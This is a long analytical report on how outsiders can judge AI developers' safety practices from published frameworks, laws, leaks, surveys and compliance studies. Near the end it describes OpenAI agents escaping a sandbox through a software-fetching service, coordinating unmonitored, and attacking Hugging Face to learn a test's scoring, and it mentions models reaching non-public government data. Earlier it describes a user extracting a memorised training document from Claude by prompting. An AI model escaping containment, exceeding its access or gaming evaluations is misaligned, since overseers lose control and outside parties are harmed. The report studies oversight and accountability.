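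A developer's safety practices can become stricter or looser while its published text stays the same. The news site The Decoder mentions reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's beta framework did not change during the last sixteen months of that period, so if the reports were right, at least some of the shortening probably happened under the same public rules.

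Anthropic now explicitly allows for gaps between its safeguards and its published descriptions of them. When it describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, it promises either to follow the description or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months, so readers could rely on an outdated description for that long even if Anthropic keeps its promise.

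Outsiders have the most trouble confirming that nothing has changed. They would see the same text and no bad news whether a developer's practice had stayed the same or had slipped without anyone noticing.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Zhu's September collection still lists version 2, from April 2025, as the latest, so OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by then.

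News reports had already given two explanations for the rewrite, and both could be true. The title of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links it to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports in its first sentence that OpenAI is rewriting the rules because it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattack skills.

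OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its text. According to The Next Web, the company made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although the monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, and admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Axios adds that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. If the new framework simply describes this monitoring, the revision will record a change OpenAI had already made.

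Other changes in the new version would suggest other causes. New rules for models still in training or testing would suggest that OpenAI had learned from the July attack. Changes only to the critical cyber level would point to Astra. If OpenAI reworded the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, legal drafting would be a good explanation, especially if its safeguards stayed the same. A broader permission to relax requirements when rivals do would be evidence that competition was the cause.

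California's law will also require OpenAI to publish a justification within thirty days of any material modification. Readers will be able to compare that justification with what OpenAI said in August and with the changes it makes.

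## What is not published: internal rules, drafts, redactions and regulatory filings

When OpenAI publishes its new framework and the justification that California requires, readers still won't see most of what its staff work from, such as the test instructions, earlier drafts and reports sent to regulators. Outsiders can't read these texts, but they can work out which of their own conclusions depend on what the texts say. They can also find out what the law allows a company to withhold. If a company withholds only what most companies would, readers can infer very little about it from that choice.

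### Five kinds of unpublished text

| Unpublished text | Hypothetical example | Conclusion it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Internal procedure that implements the framework | Instructions for running a biology test | That staff apply the rule as strictly, or as loosely, as the public wording suggests |
| Fuller version for a regulator | A forecast of when models will reach the next risk level | That the company hasn't worked out a detail because the public text omits it |
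| Redacted passage | A blacked-out security measure | That a commitment missing from the new version has ended |
| Abandoned draft | A stricter threshold that managers rejected | That the company never considered an alternative |
| Internal rule with no public counterpart | Guidance on what a chatbot may say to children | That the framework covers everything the company has rules about |

Internal procedures probably matter most. Suppose a company promises in its framework that people will oversee an AI model that edits the software used to train its successor. An expert might read every edit or only one in fifty, and either procedure would be compatible with the promise. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert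 reviews, and how.

They also explain why a company might not want to publish this information. Details about how it uses its models could help competitors, and details about its safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. But they concede that some companies will also worry that the details would make them look bad. Outside readers can't tell whether a company left something out for security or to avoid embarrassment.

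Redactions are more informative than other gaps because they show that a text exists. A company that puts its procedures in a separate, unpublished manual has nothing to redact, so a framework with no redactions may disclose less than one with several. Redactions also make versions harder to compare, because a researcher may record a newly redacted commitment as removed.

Withdrawn public versions, such as Anthropic's three missing compliance texts, are a different problem, since people outside the company may have copies.

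### What California lets a company withhold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the state's disclosure law. Its main duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Such a company must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. This description can be quite general, and the act does not require the company to publish the procedures behind it. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a system card and keep the full assessments internal.

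The public will see even less about models that a company uses internally. The company sends a summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know the contents. A historian who finds no public assessment of these models therefore can't conclude that the company never made one.

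A company may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, although a company could try to describe an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. The company must describe the type of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act doesn't require it to send that text to the state, so officials may never compare the two versions.

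Companies must justify a material modification within thirty days, which gives readers some of what they want to know about revisions. But Zhu points out that the act doesn't define "material modification", and a company can justify a revision without listing the commitments it changed. The few revisions so far give no sign that the act made companies' accounts more complete. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three version pairs completed before the act took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards.

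### How the ban on false statements affects credibility

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that breaks the ban, or fails to comply with its framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

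This improves how safety documents do on Scott's test of credibility, but much more for claims that can be checked. An investigator could check "We ran this test on every model we released this year" against the company's logs, so a company would be rash to publish it if it were untrue. "We may run further tests" is almost impossible to disprove. The ban therefore gives company lawyers one more reason to prefer "may", and it could make the documents more truthful but less informative.

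The ban is less effective against broken promises, because it is hard to prove that a company never meant to keep a promise. The separate penalty for failing to comply with a framework more directly encourages companies to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to make fewer.

I would not put too much weight on either penalty.

 

The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and the attorney general has to learn that a statement was false before seeking a penalty. The ban on false statements did not exist in 2024, so it does not make a framework from that year better evidence of what its developer was doing then.

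### What the EU's AI Office sees

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, the regulator gets the full text of a company's safety documents and the public may get only a summary, whereas California relies mainly on publication.

A company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office its unredacted framework, and each update to it, within five business days of confirming them. Every update needs a changelog of how and why the framework changed. The company also commits to publishing summarised versions of its framework and model reports "as necessary". A reader who finds no changelog on the company's website therefore can't tell whether the AI Office has one.

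The full framework must also contain information that companies rarely publicize, such as an estimate, with reasons, of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The lack of an estimate in the public version isn't evidence that the company hasn't made one.

The model reports are more detailed still. For each model, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would fail. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It can redact only what national security law requires. If an argument looks thin in a system card, the version in the model report may be much fuller or just as thin.

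The yearly framework assessment must also record any instances in which the company didn't follow its framework, and why. The code doesn't require companies to publish this assessment, though it is probably the document that a historian of these companies would most like to read. It may at least survive, because signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

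| Text | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published, with redactions allowed | Unredacted to the AI Office, public summary "as necessary" |
| Reasons for a revision | Published within 30 days if the change is material | In the changelog that comes with each update |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Summary published | Full report to the AI Office, public summary "as necessary" |
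| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the state | Internal uses described in the report to the AI Office |

Zhu notes that the AI Office already receives what it would need to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory. Unlike outsiders, it could also compare the full and public versions of a framework to see what each company leaves out.

### New York and Illinois

Charnock and colleagues list New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the EU code as sources of private reports to regulators. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance record to study yet.

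Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. An auditor can read a company's internal procedures and check whether they match its published framework. How much the public learns depends on how much of the audit report is published. A statement that the company passed would be of limited use without the auditor's criteria, because a company can easily comply with vague rules.

### Meta's chatbot standards

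Internal documents sometimes become public. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors.

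Meta's safety framework at the time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It didn't cover flirting with children, so the leaked internal standards didn't contradict it, though they did conflict with the other policies that the spokesman described. The case shows how little readers can learn from a framework about the rest of a company's safety policy.

The approvals make this document much better evidence than an anonymous draft, because they show that Meta had adopted the standards as a working rule. In a text of that length, some of the people who approved it could easily have missed the passages about children. Meta's explanation that the examples were errors could therefore be true, but the examples were part of the rules until Meta removed them.

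The standards also can't show how often the chatbots had such conversations. A rule sets a limit that a chatbot may rarely approach or often exceed. To find out, a researcher would need chat logs or tests of the chatbots from that period.

### Anthropic's character-training document

The second case is odder because the text came from the AI model itself. In late November 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. The model had been trained on the document and had memorised much of it. Weiss ran his prompts repeatedly and looked for passages that came out the same each time.

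Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, soon confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had used in training. She said the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate, and that Anthropic intended to publish the full document. In January 2026, the company published a new document of this kind, which it calls Claude's constitution.

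Before that, the main public document was a 2023 constitution, a list of short principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic had also published posts about Claude's character and some of the standing instructions it gives the model. Anyone who assumed that Opus 4.5 was trained with the 2023 list would have been relying on an outdated document, with no way to know it. The case also shows that a company can use a text well before it publishes one like it. Anthropic started training models this way before January 2026.

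The extracted text is weaker evidence for the wording of particular sentences. If a passage comes out identically ten times, the model has probably memorised it, but it may have memorised a mistake. Comparing the passage with the January constitution doesn't settle this, because a difference could be an extraction error or Anthropic could have rewritten the sentence in the meantime. Only the original file could show which. A researcher should therefore cite the extracted text as a reconstruction and avoid resting an argument on its exact wording.

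Regulators may now see such documents before the public does. The European Commission's code requires model reports in which a company must specify the principles it intends a model to follow, how the model should prioritise them, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

### What a draft proves

A draft is evidence that someone considered a wording. The history of SB 53 shows how different the adopted text can be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, two months before it became law. These are some of the differences:

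| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes procedures "in specific detail" | Describes how the company "approaches" each subject |
| Risks from internal use | Company publishes its assessments | Company sends the state a confidential summary |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030, under a proposed amendment | None |
| Following the framework | Company must "implement" it | Company must "implement" and "comply with" it |
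| False statements | Ban covers risk and its management | Ban also covers compliance with the framework |

Californians cannot read companies' assessments of their internal models, though a historian who had only the July text would report that they can. The legislature also made the last two provisions stricter, so its changes did not all weaken the bill.

The final law is available for comparison here, but the final version of a leaked company draft often isn't. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than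 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Much of SB 53 covers these subjects, so a bill with this wording might have removed some of the duties that produce the documents researchers now study.

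Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that Anthropic's version made it much harder to block a model and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. By 20 October, Anthropic had told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

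The leak is good evidence that Anthropic considered this wording and was willing to show it to lawmakers. It doesn't show that the wording was Anthropic's final position, and Congress hadn't adopted it. Anthropic's explanation is hard to assess, because the company may have meant something narrower all along, or it may have meant what it wrote and changed its mind when people objected. The rewritten version will help somewhat, since a clarification should leave most of the substance unchanged.

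The draft's thresholds define when the government could stop a company, and they mirror the ones in California's laws. Readers can't infer from them when Anthropic would hold back one of its own models.

Companies' positions on legislation also change quickly. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026 asked California to extend the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing. Even a genuine leaked OpenAI memo from 2025 might therefore be a poor guide to what the company wanted a year later.

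### Why leaked texts are a poor sample

For a company's internal rules to leak, someone with access has to want them to become public, and a journalist has to think they are worth a story. Neither is likely if the rules match the published framework, so cases like these don't show that companies' internal rules are usually worse than their public ones.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a company has 100 internal rules, of which 10 conflict with its public statements. If each conflicting rule has a 30% chance of leaking and each of the others has a 1% chance, an average of 3 conflicting rules and 0.9 other rules would leak. About 77% of the leaked rules would then be conflicting ones, although they make up only 10% of all the rules. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so we cannot correct for the bias.

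Which documents leak also depends on how they can get out. Many people across Capitol Hill had read Anthropic's bill, and any of them could have passed it on. Anthropic's character document came out because the model had memorised it. A security procedure that only twelve people can open, and that no model has been trained on, is much less likely to leak in either way. Companies also leak their own documents when it suits them, which biases the sample in the other direction.

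Publicity can also lead developers to change the texts. Meta removed passages after Reuters asked about them, and Anthropic promised to rewrite its bill within days. A leaked rule may no longer apply by the time a researcher reads it, and its replacement usually doesn't leak.

Leaks are still useful for disproving general claims. One genuine leaked document is enough to refute the claim that a company has no internal rules on a subject, or that its internal rules always match its public ones, though it can't show how often the two differ.

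California's SB 53 may make leaks to the press even less representative. The law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These provisions don't mention journalists, so employees who want legal protection have a reason to use the official channels, where their reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly report on these disclosures, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

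## Judging compliance from the public record

Since leaks can't show how often companies keep their promises, outsiders mostly work from what companies choose to publish. They divide a promise into specific requirements, search for public evidence that the company met each one, and add up the results. This is like scoring the text of a framework, except that the evidence must concern what the company did.

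Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied this method to 16 companies. Seven signed the commitments in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what models can do. Anyone checking compliance with a safety framework would face the same problems, although the commitments are not frameworks themselves.

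### Turning a promise into a checklist

The White House text was too vague to score directly. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into four yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and wrote 30 for all eight commitments.

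Each indicator then needs a rule about what counts as evidence. A company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it named the team and published something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard. More companies would probably have passed if naming a team had been enough, and perhaps none would have if the rule had required an example of the team stopping a release.

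The researchers searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. They read the main documents themselves and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means a news report of a broken promise can't lower a company's score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that got a point therefore took a relevant step but may still have broken the promise in other ways.

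Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the researchers call substantial agreement. But with only two possible scores, chance alone would produce agreement about half the time or more, so Krippendorff's alpha can't have been higher than about 1 − 0.244/0.5 = 0.51, well below his minimum of 0.667. The whole team discussed the disagreements before settling the final scores and published a justification for each score, but another team could still reach noticeably different totals.

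### What the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, but it had signed only about five months before the evidence cut-off.

| Commitment | Average | A complication in reading the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no audio or visual models get the points automatically |
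| Public reporting | 64% | This is the only commitment that requires publication |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is especially vague |
| Information sharing | 53% | Every company gets one of the four points for joining the same government consortium |
| Testing by people who play the attacker | 35% | Some companies describe testing but not which risks it covers |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | Ordinary commercial services don't count |
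| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | A general reward programme counts only if it covers AI |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Details could help thieves |

Anthropic made no audio or visual models, so it automatically got all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%).

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores one company, Palantir, inconsistently. In the abstract and introduction, the average is 17% and Palantir is one of 11 companies that scored zero. In the results tables, Palantir has all three points, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten zeros. The overall average of 53.3% includes those three points and would be 52.7% without them. So the study's two best-known figures, 53% and 17%, use different scores for Palantir. The conclusion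 that companies did badly on protecting model weights holds with either score.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may have done more to keep their promises, but better documentation could explain some of the gap. They are among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write system cards and policy pages, and the forum has published guidance partly to help companies comply with commitments like these.

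### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the search didn't find enough public evidence to award the point. This could happen for several reasons:

- The company doesn't follow the practice.
- It follows the practice but has published nothing about it.
- It has published something, but not enough to satisfy the rule.
- The promise didn't apply to it.

Adobe's zero for internal testing is of the third kind. The company says it tests its Firefly image generator by simulating attacks, but the researchers couldn't tell which risks the tests cover. Anthropic's policy describes tools for controlling access but doesn't specify that they restrict access to model weights, so Anthropic also got a zero for the indicator on access to weights.

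Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so the fourth kind is probably common for model weights. The version companies signed in July 2023 also applied only to models more powerful than any then available. As in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a critic has to show that the rule applied before claiming the company broke it.

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. If a company promises a report and does not publish it, outsiders can see that it has broken the promise. For example, xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which it published only in August. But a company can keep a promise to protect its weights without publishing anything, so its silence does not show that it has broken that promise.

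Wang and colleagues accept this, but they consider it fair to score public evidence because the companies made their promises publicly and have said they support transparency. That is a good reason to expect more disclosure, but a lack of public evidence doesn't show that a company broke its promise. For model weights, the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection at 10 or 11 companies. The study doesn't support the much stronger claim that those companies failed to protect their models.

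Reports to the police show that companies can have a practice without publishing the rules for it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 public documents from six American AI companies to learn when the companies would report a user's private conversation without a government request. None of the companies disclosed the specific facts that would lead to a report. But in September 2026, Anthropic contacted the authorities about a woman in Florida who had told its Claude model that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic must have had some way of deciding to make that report, whether or not it was written down.

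The same study shows that a checklist's result can depend on which document the researcher treats as authoritative. Companies had broad provisions about sharing data and narrower notices about safety, and none explained which took precedence. Cheon and colleagues found that their assessment of what a company could report changed depending on which they followed.

### How much silence should change a reader's mind

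A company's silence about a practice is evidence that it doesn't follow the practice only to the extent that a company following it would have mentioned it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a company follows a practice. Suppose also that companies that follow it say so half the time, and that 5% of companies that don't follow it falsely claim they do. Among 1,000 such companies, 600 would follow the practice, and 300 of those would say so. Of the 400 that don't, 20 would claim that they do.

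If a company claims to follow the practice, the probability that it does is 300/320, or 0.94. If it says nothing, the probability is 300/680, or 0.44. Silence should lower the reader's confidence, but a silent company, which would get a zero on a checklist, is still almost as likely as not to follow the practice.

The next table changes only how often companies that follow the practice disclose it:

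| Companies with the practice that disclose it | Probability after a claim | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.14 |

When few companies with a practice disclose it, silence only lowers the probability that a company has it from 0.60 to 0.59. A claim to have the practice is also less convincing, because a larger share of such claims are false. When nearly every company with the practice discloses it, silence is strong evidence that a company doesn't have it.

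Security against theft is probably closer to the first row, since companies have good reasons to keep the details private. Reward programmes for reporting flaws are closer to the last row, because people need to know about a programme to send it reports. Wang and colleagues make the same point about companies' incentives. Eight companies scored zero for these programmes, and those zeros are better evidence of a missing practice than the larger number of zeros for model weight security.

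Nobody knows the real disclosure rates, and they differ between companies. If a company describes its security in detail but leaves out one standard measure, the omission is stronger evidence that the company lacks it than the same omission would be at a company that publishes very little.

When a company publishes nothing about several practices, those omissions also shouldn't count as independent evidence. A company may score zero on ten practices only because its lawyers discourage publication. Repeating the calculation for each zero would make the reader far too confident that the company follows none of the ten practices.

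### Asking the companies

Researchers can try to fill these gaps by sending questions to the companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, shows how much difference this can make. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, review its three editions:

| Edition | Source of evidence | Average score |
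|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Information that companies had already made public | 37 |
| 2024 | Reports that companies prepared for the index | 58 |
| 2025 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own searches for six | 41 |

In 2024, companies published new information relating to an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of that information earned points, the average score without it would have been only about 41. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from asking companies to describe what they were already doing. The new answers also showed that some earlier gaps hadn't hidden anything. Several companies, for instance, explained that they didn't use human labour to create training data, so they had no treatment of such workers to report.

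The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. It doesn't measure how much less the average company disclosed, because Wan and colleagues introduced new indicators and scored a different set of companies. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, but companies that were more open may also have been more willing to write one. Some companies did become less open, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

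This index measures disclosure, so a zero is much easier to interpret than in the White House study. But a high score isn't evidence of good safety practices. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, although it was missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with a safety framework.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using public evidence and a 35-question survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

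In the survey, some companies disclosed facts that outsiders would have struggled to learn from their documents. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it hadn't commissioned independent testing for dangerous abilities before releasing its model. In a study based only on public documents, Z.ai might have got the same score of zero as a company that had commissioned tests and not mentioned them. OpenAI said outside testers had finished only after it had made the model broadly available to its own staff.

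Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that its summary model card didn't mention them. It still chose the survey answer that its documentation described all such changes. It explained that the answer was true of the fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, the model it considered its last new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. Anyone who recorded only the multiple-choice answer would have missed that it didn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

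Readers also have to check which model an answer is about. The printed survey lists GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the companies' answers refer to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

A survey answer is still only the company's own account. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. The title of its announcement for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), is therefore a stronger claim than the method can usually support.

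Only five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the other four as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, fell from fourth place to seventh. Its practices may have got worse, but the reviewers also had less information about them, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

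The institute writes that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommends that the company build one. Since xAI didn't answer the survey, it would be better to ask the company first whether it has such a team. A refusal to answer that specific question would be more informative than an unanswered survey.

#### Sending companies the record to correct

Researchers can also show companies their findings and invite corrections. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They searched 539 documents for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks, and estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies didn't publicly acknowledge any of them.

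Before writing up the results, the researchers emailed 178 companies a link to the documents they had collected. 173 emails arrived, and 16 companies (about 9%) responded. The researchers attribute all 539 documents to website searches, annual reports and searches by AI agents, so the companies' replies don't seem to have added any.

This is weak evidence that the collection was complete. Most companies didn't reply, and an email to an investor-relations address may not have reached anyone who knew about AI policy. Even if all 16 companies had confirmed that nothing was missing, and they were a random sample, as many as 17% of companies could still have had a missing document, at the 95% confidence level. The companies that replied probably weren't a random sample, since those with documents to add had more reason to respond.

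Even if every company had responded, those that manage a risk without publishing anything would have had no documents to send, because the researchers asked about missing public documents. Saeri and colleagues say they have probably underestimated companies' risk management for this reason.

The choice of documents can also lead to undercounting. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment and 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination. But the researchers left out model cards, where developers often discuss tests for misalignment. They also left out OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares weren't publicly traded. The 15% figure therefore covers only what some developers said in corporate documents, and the share that works on misalignment may be much higher.

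### Fields where researchers measured conduct separately

All these studies rely mainly on what companies disclose. In some other fields, researchers have compared a company's words with separate evidence of its conduct.

In a 2020 study, *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow and colleagues used a tool named PoliCheck to compare Android apps' privacy policies with the personal data the apps sent out. Many of the policies left out or misdescribed some of this data. The tool also checked who received the data, since a policy may disclose that the developer collects a user's location without disclosing that an advertising company gets it too. Similarly, if an AI company promises independent testing, evidence that its own staff tested the model doesn't show that it kept the promise.

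The share of inaccurate privacy policies can't be used to estimate how many AI companies break their safety promises, because anyone can install an app and record what it sends, but outsiders can't watch an AI company decide whether to delay a release. The study does show that inaccurate policies can be common even where outsiders can check them.

Codes of conduct are closer to safety frameworks, because they are also general rules that a company writes for its own staff. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed the research on whether such codes improve behaviour. Some studies found that they did, while others found a weak effect or none. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement to differences in definitions and methods and to a lack of theory.

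This research supports neither the assumption that a company with a written code will generally follow it nor the assumption that codes are only for show. But the codes mostly cover matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest, and much of the evidence comes from asking people about their own or their colleagues' behaviour. Following a rule against accepting gifts is also simpler than finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

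Climate reporting provides some evidence that disclosure can change conduct. According to research that Saeri and colleagues cite, after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Researchers could measure this because emissions can be compared across companies and years. AI safety has no such measure yet. If California's disclosure law led companies to test their models more carefully, outsiders would probably see longer system cards first, and they couldn't tell from those alone whether the testing had improved.

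## What incidents, court evidence and inside evaluators add

Some evidence comes from closer to the work than a system card or a survey answer. After an incident, a company has to explain what its staff and models were doing. Courts can make witnesses answer questions under oath, and in 2026 outside assessors began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. But in each case someone decides what the public gets to see:

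| Source | Who controls access | What is often missing | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's admission that it broke a rule | The company | Breaches it hasn't noticed or doesn't accept as breaches | Towards breaches that would have come out anyway |
| Incident report | The company, unless a victim reports first | Incidents that harmed nobody outside | Towards dramatic cases, and causes the company can fix |
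| Testimony and exhibits | Lawyers on both sides, and the judge | Anything irrelevant to the legal claims | Towards the case of whoever chose the evidence |
| Staff account | The current or former employee | Documents the person never saw or can't share | Critical from people the company fired, favourable from people it still pays |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by contract | Redacted evidence, and subjects outside the agreed scope | Towards areas the company was willing to open |

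### Admissions and the Hugging Face attack

Companies rarely seem to admit publicly that they have broken their own frameworks, and the EU code doesn't require signatories to publish their records of such cases. After an incident, a company is more likely to admit that its safeguards were too weak than that it broke its framework.

OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes OpenAI's statement that the attack pointed to a need for better alignment, stronger cyber protections during evaluations and more monitoring of internal tests.

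OpenAI had been measuring how good its models were at hacking, so it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software. The models got out through a flaw in that service and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test.

Later accounts, including the investigation that METR published on 26 August, added to this picture and partly contradicted it:

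| Subject | What OpenAI had said | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Strict controls and constant oversight of testing, by California's account | OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped |
| Scale | "A combination of models" | METR described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Purpose | Finding the answers to the test | METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked |

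The conflict over oversight is the most serious of these, but it is uncertain what OpenAI had assured the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had given these assurances. The state is suing OpenAI and is paraphrasing what the company said. A researcher needs the original statement to see when OpenAI made it and whether it covered tests of unreleased models.

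The two accounts of scale are consistent, because a company can run hundreds of copies of one model as separate agents. But someone who read only the July statement would probably have imagined something much smaller.

Hugging Face's report is valuable because OpenAI did not control it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. If the models had attacked a less watchful company, the public might have learned about it much later or never.

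Disclosure took longer in another case. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The access to a Medicare portal became public only in September, so an August assessment of OpenAI's containment would have included the Hugging Face attack but missed this earlier incident.

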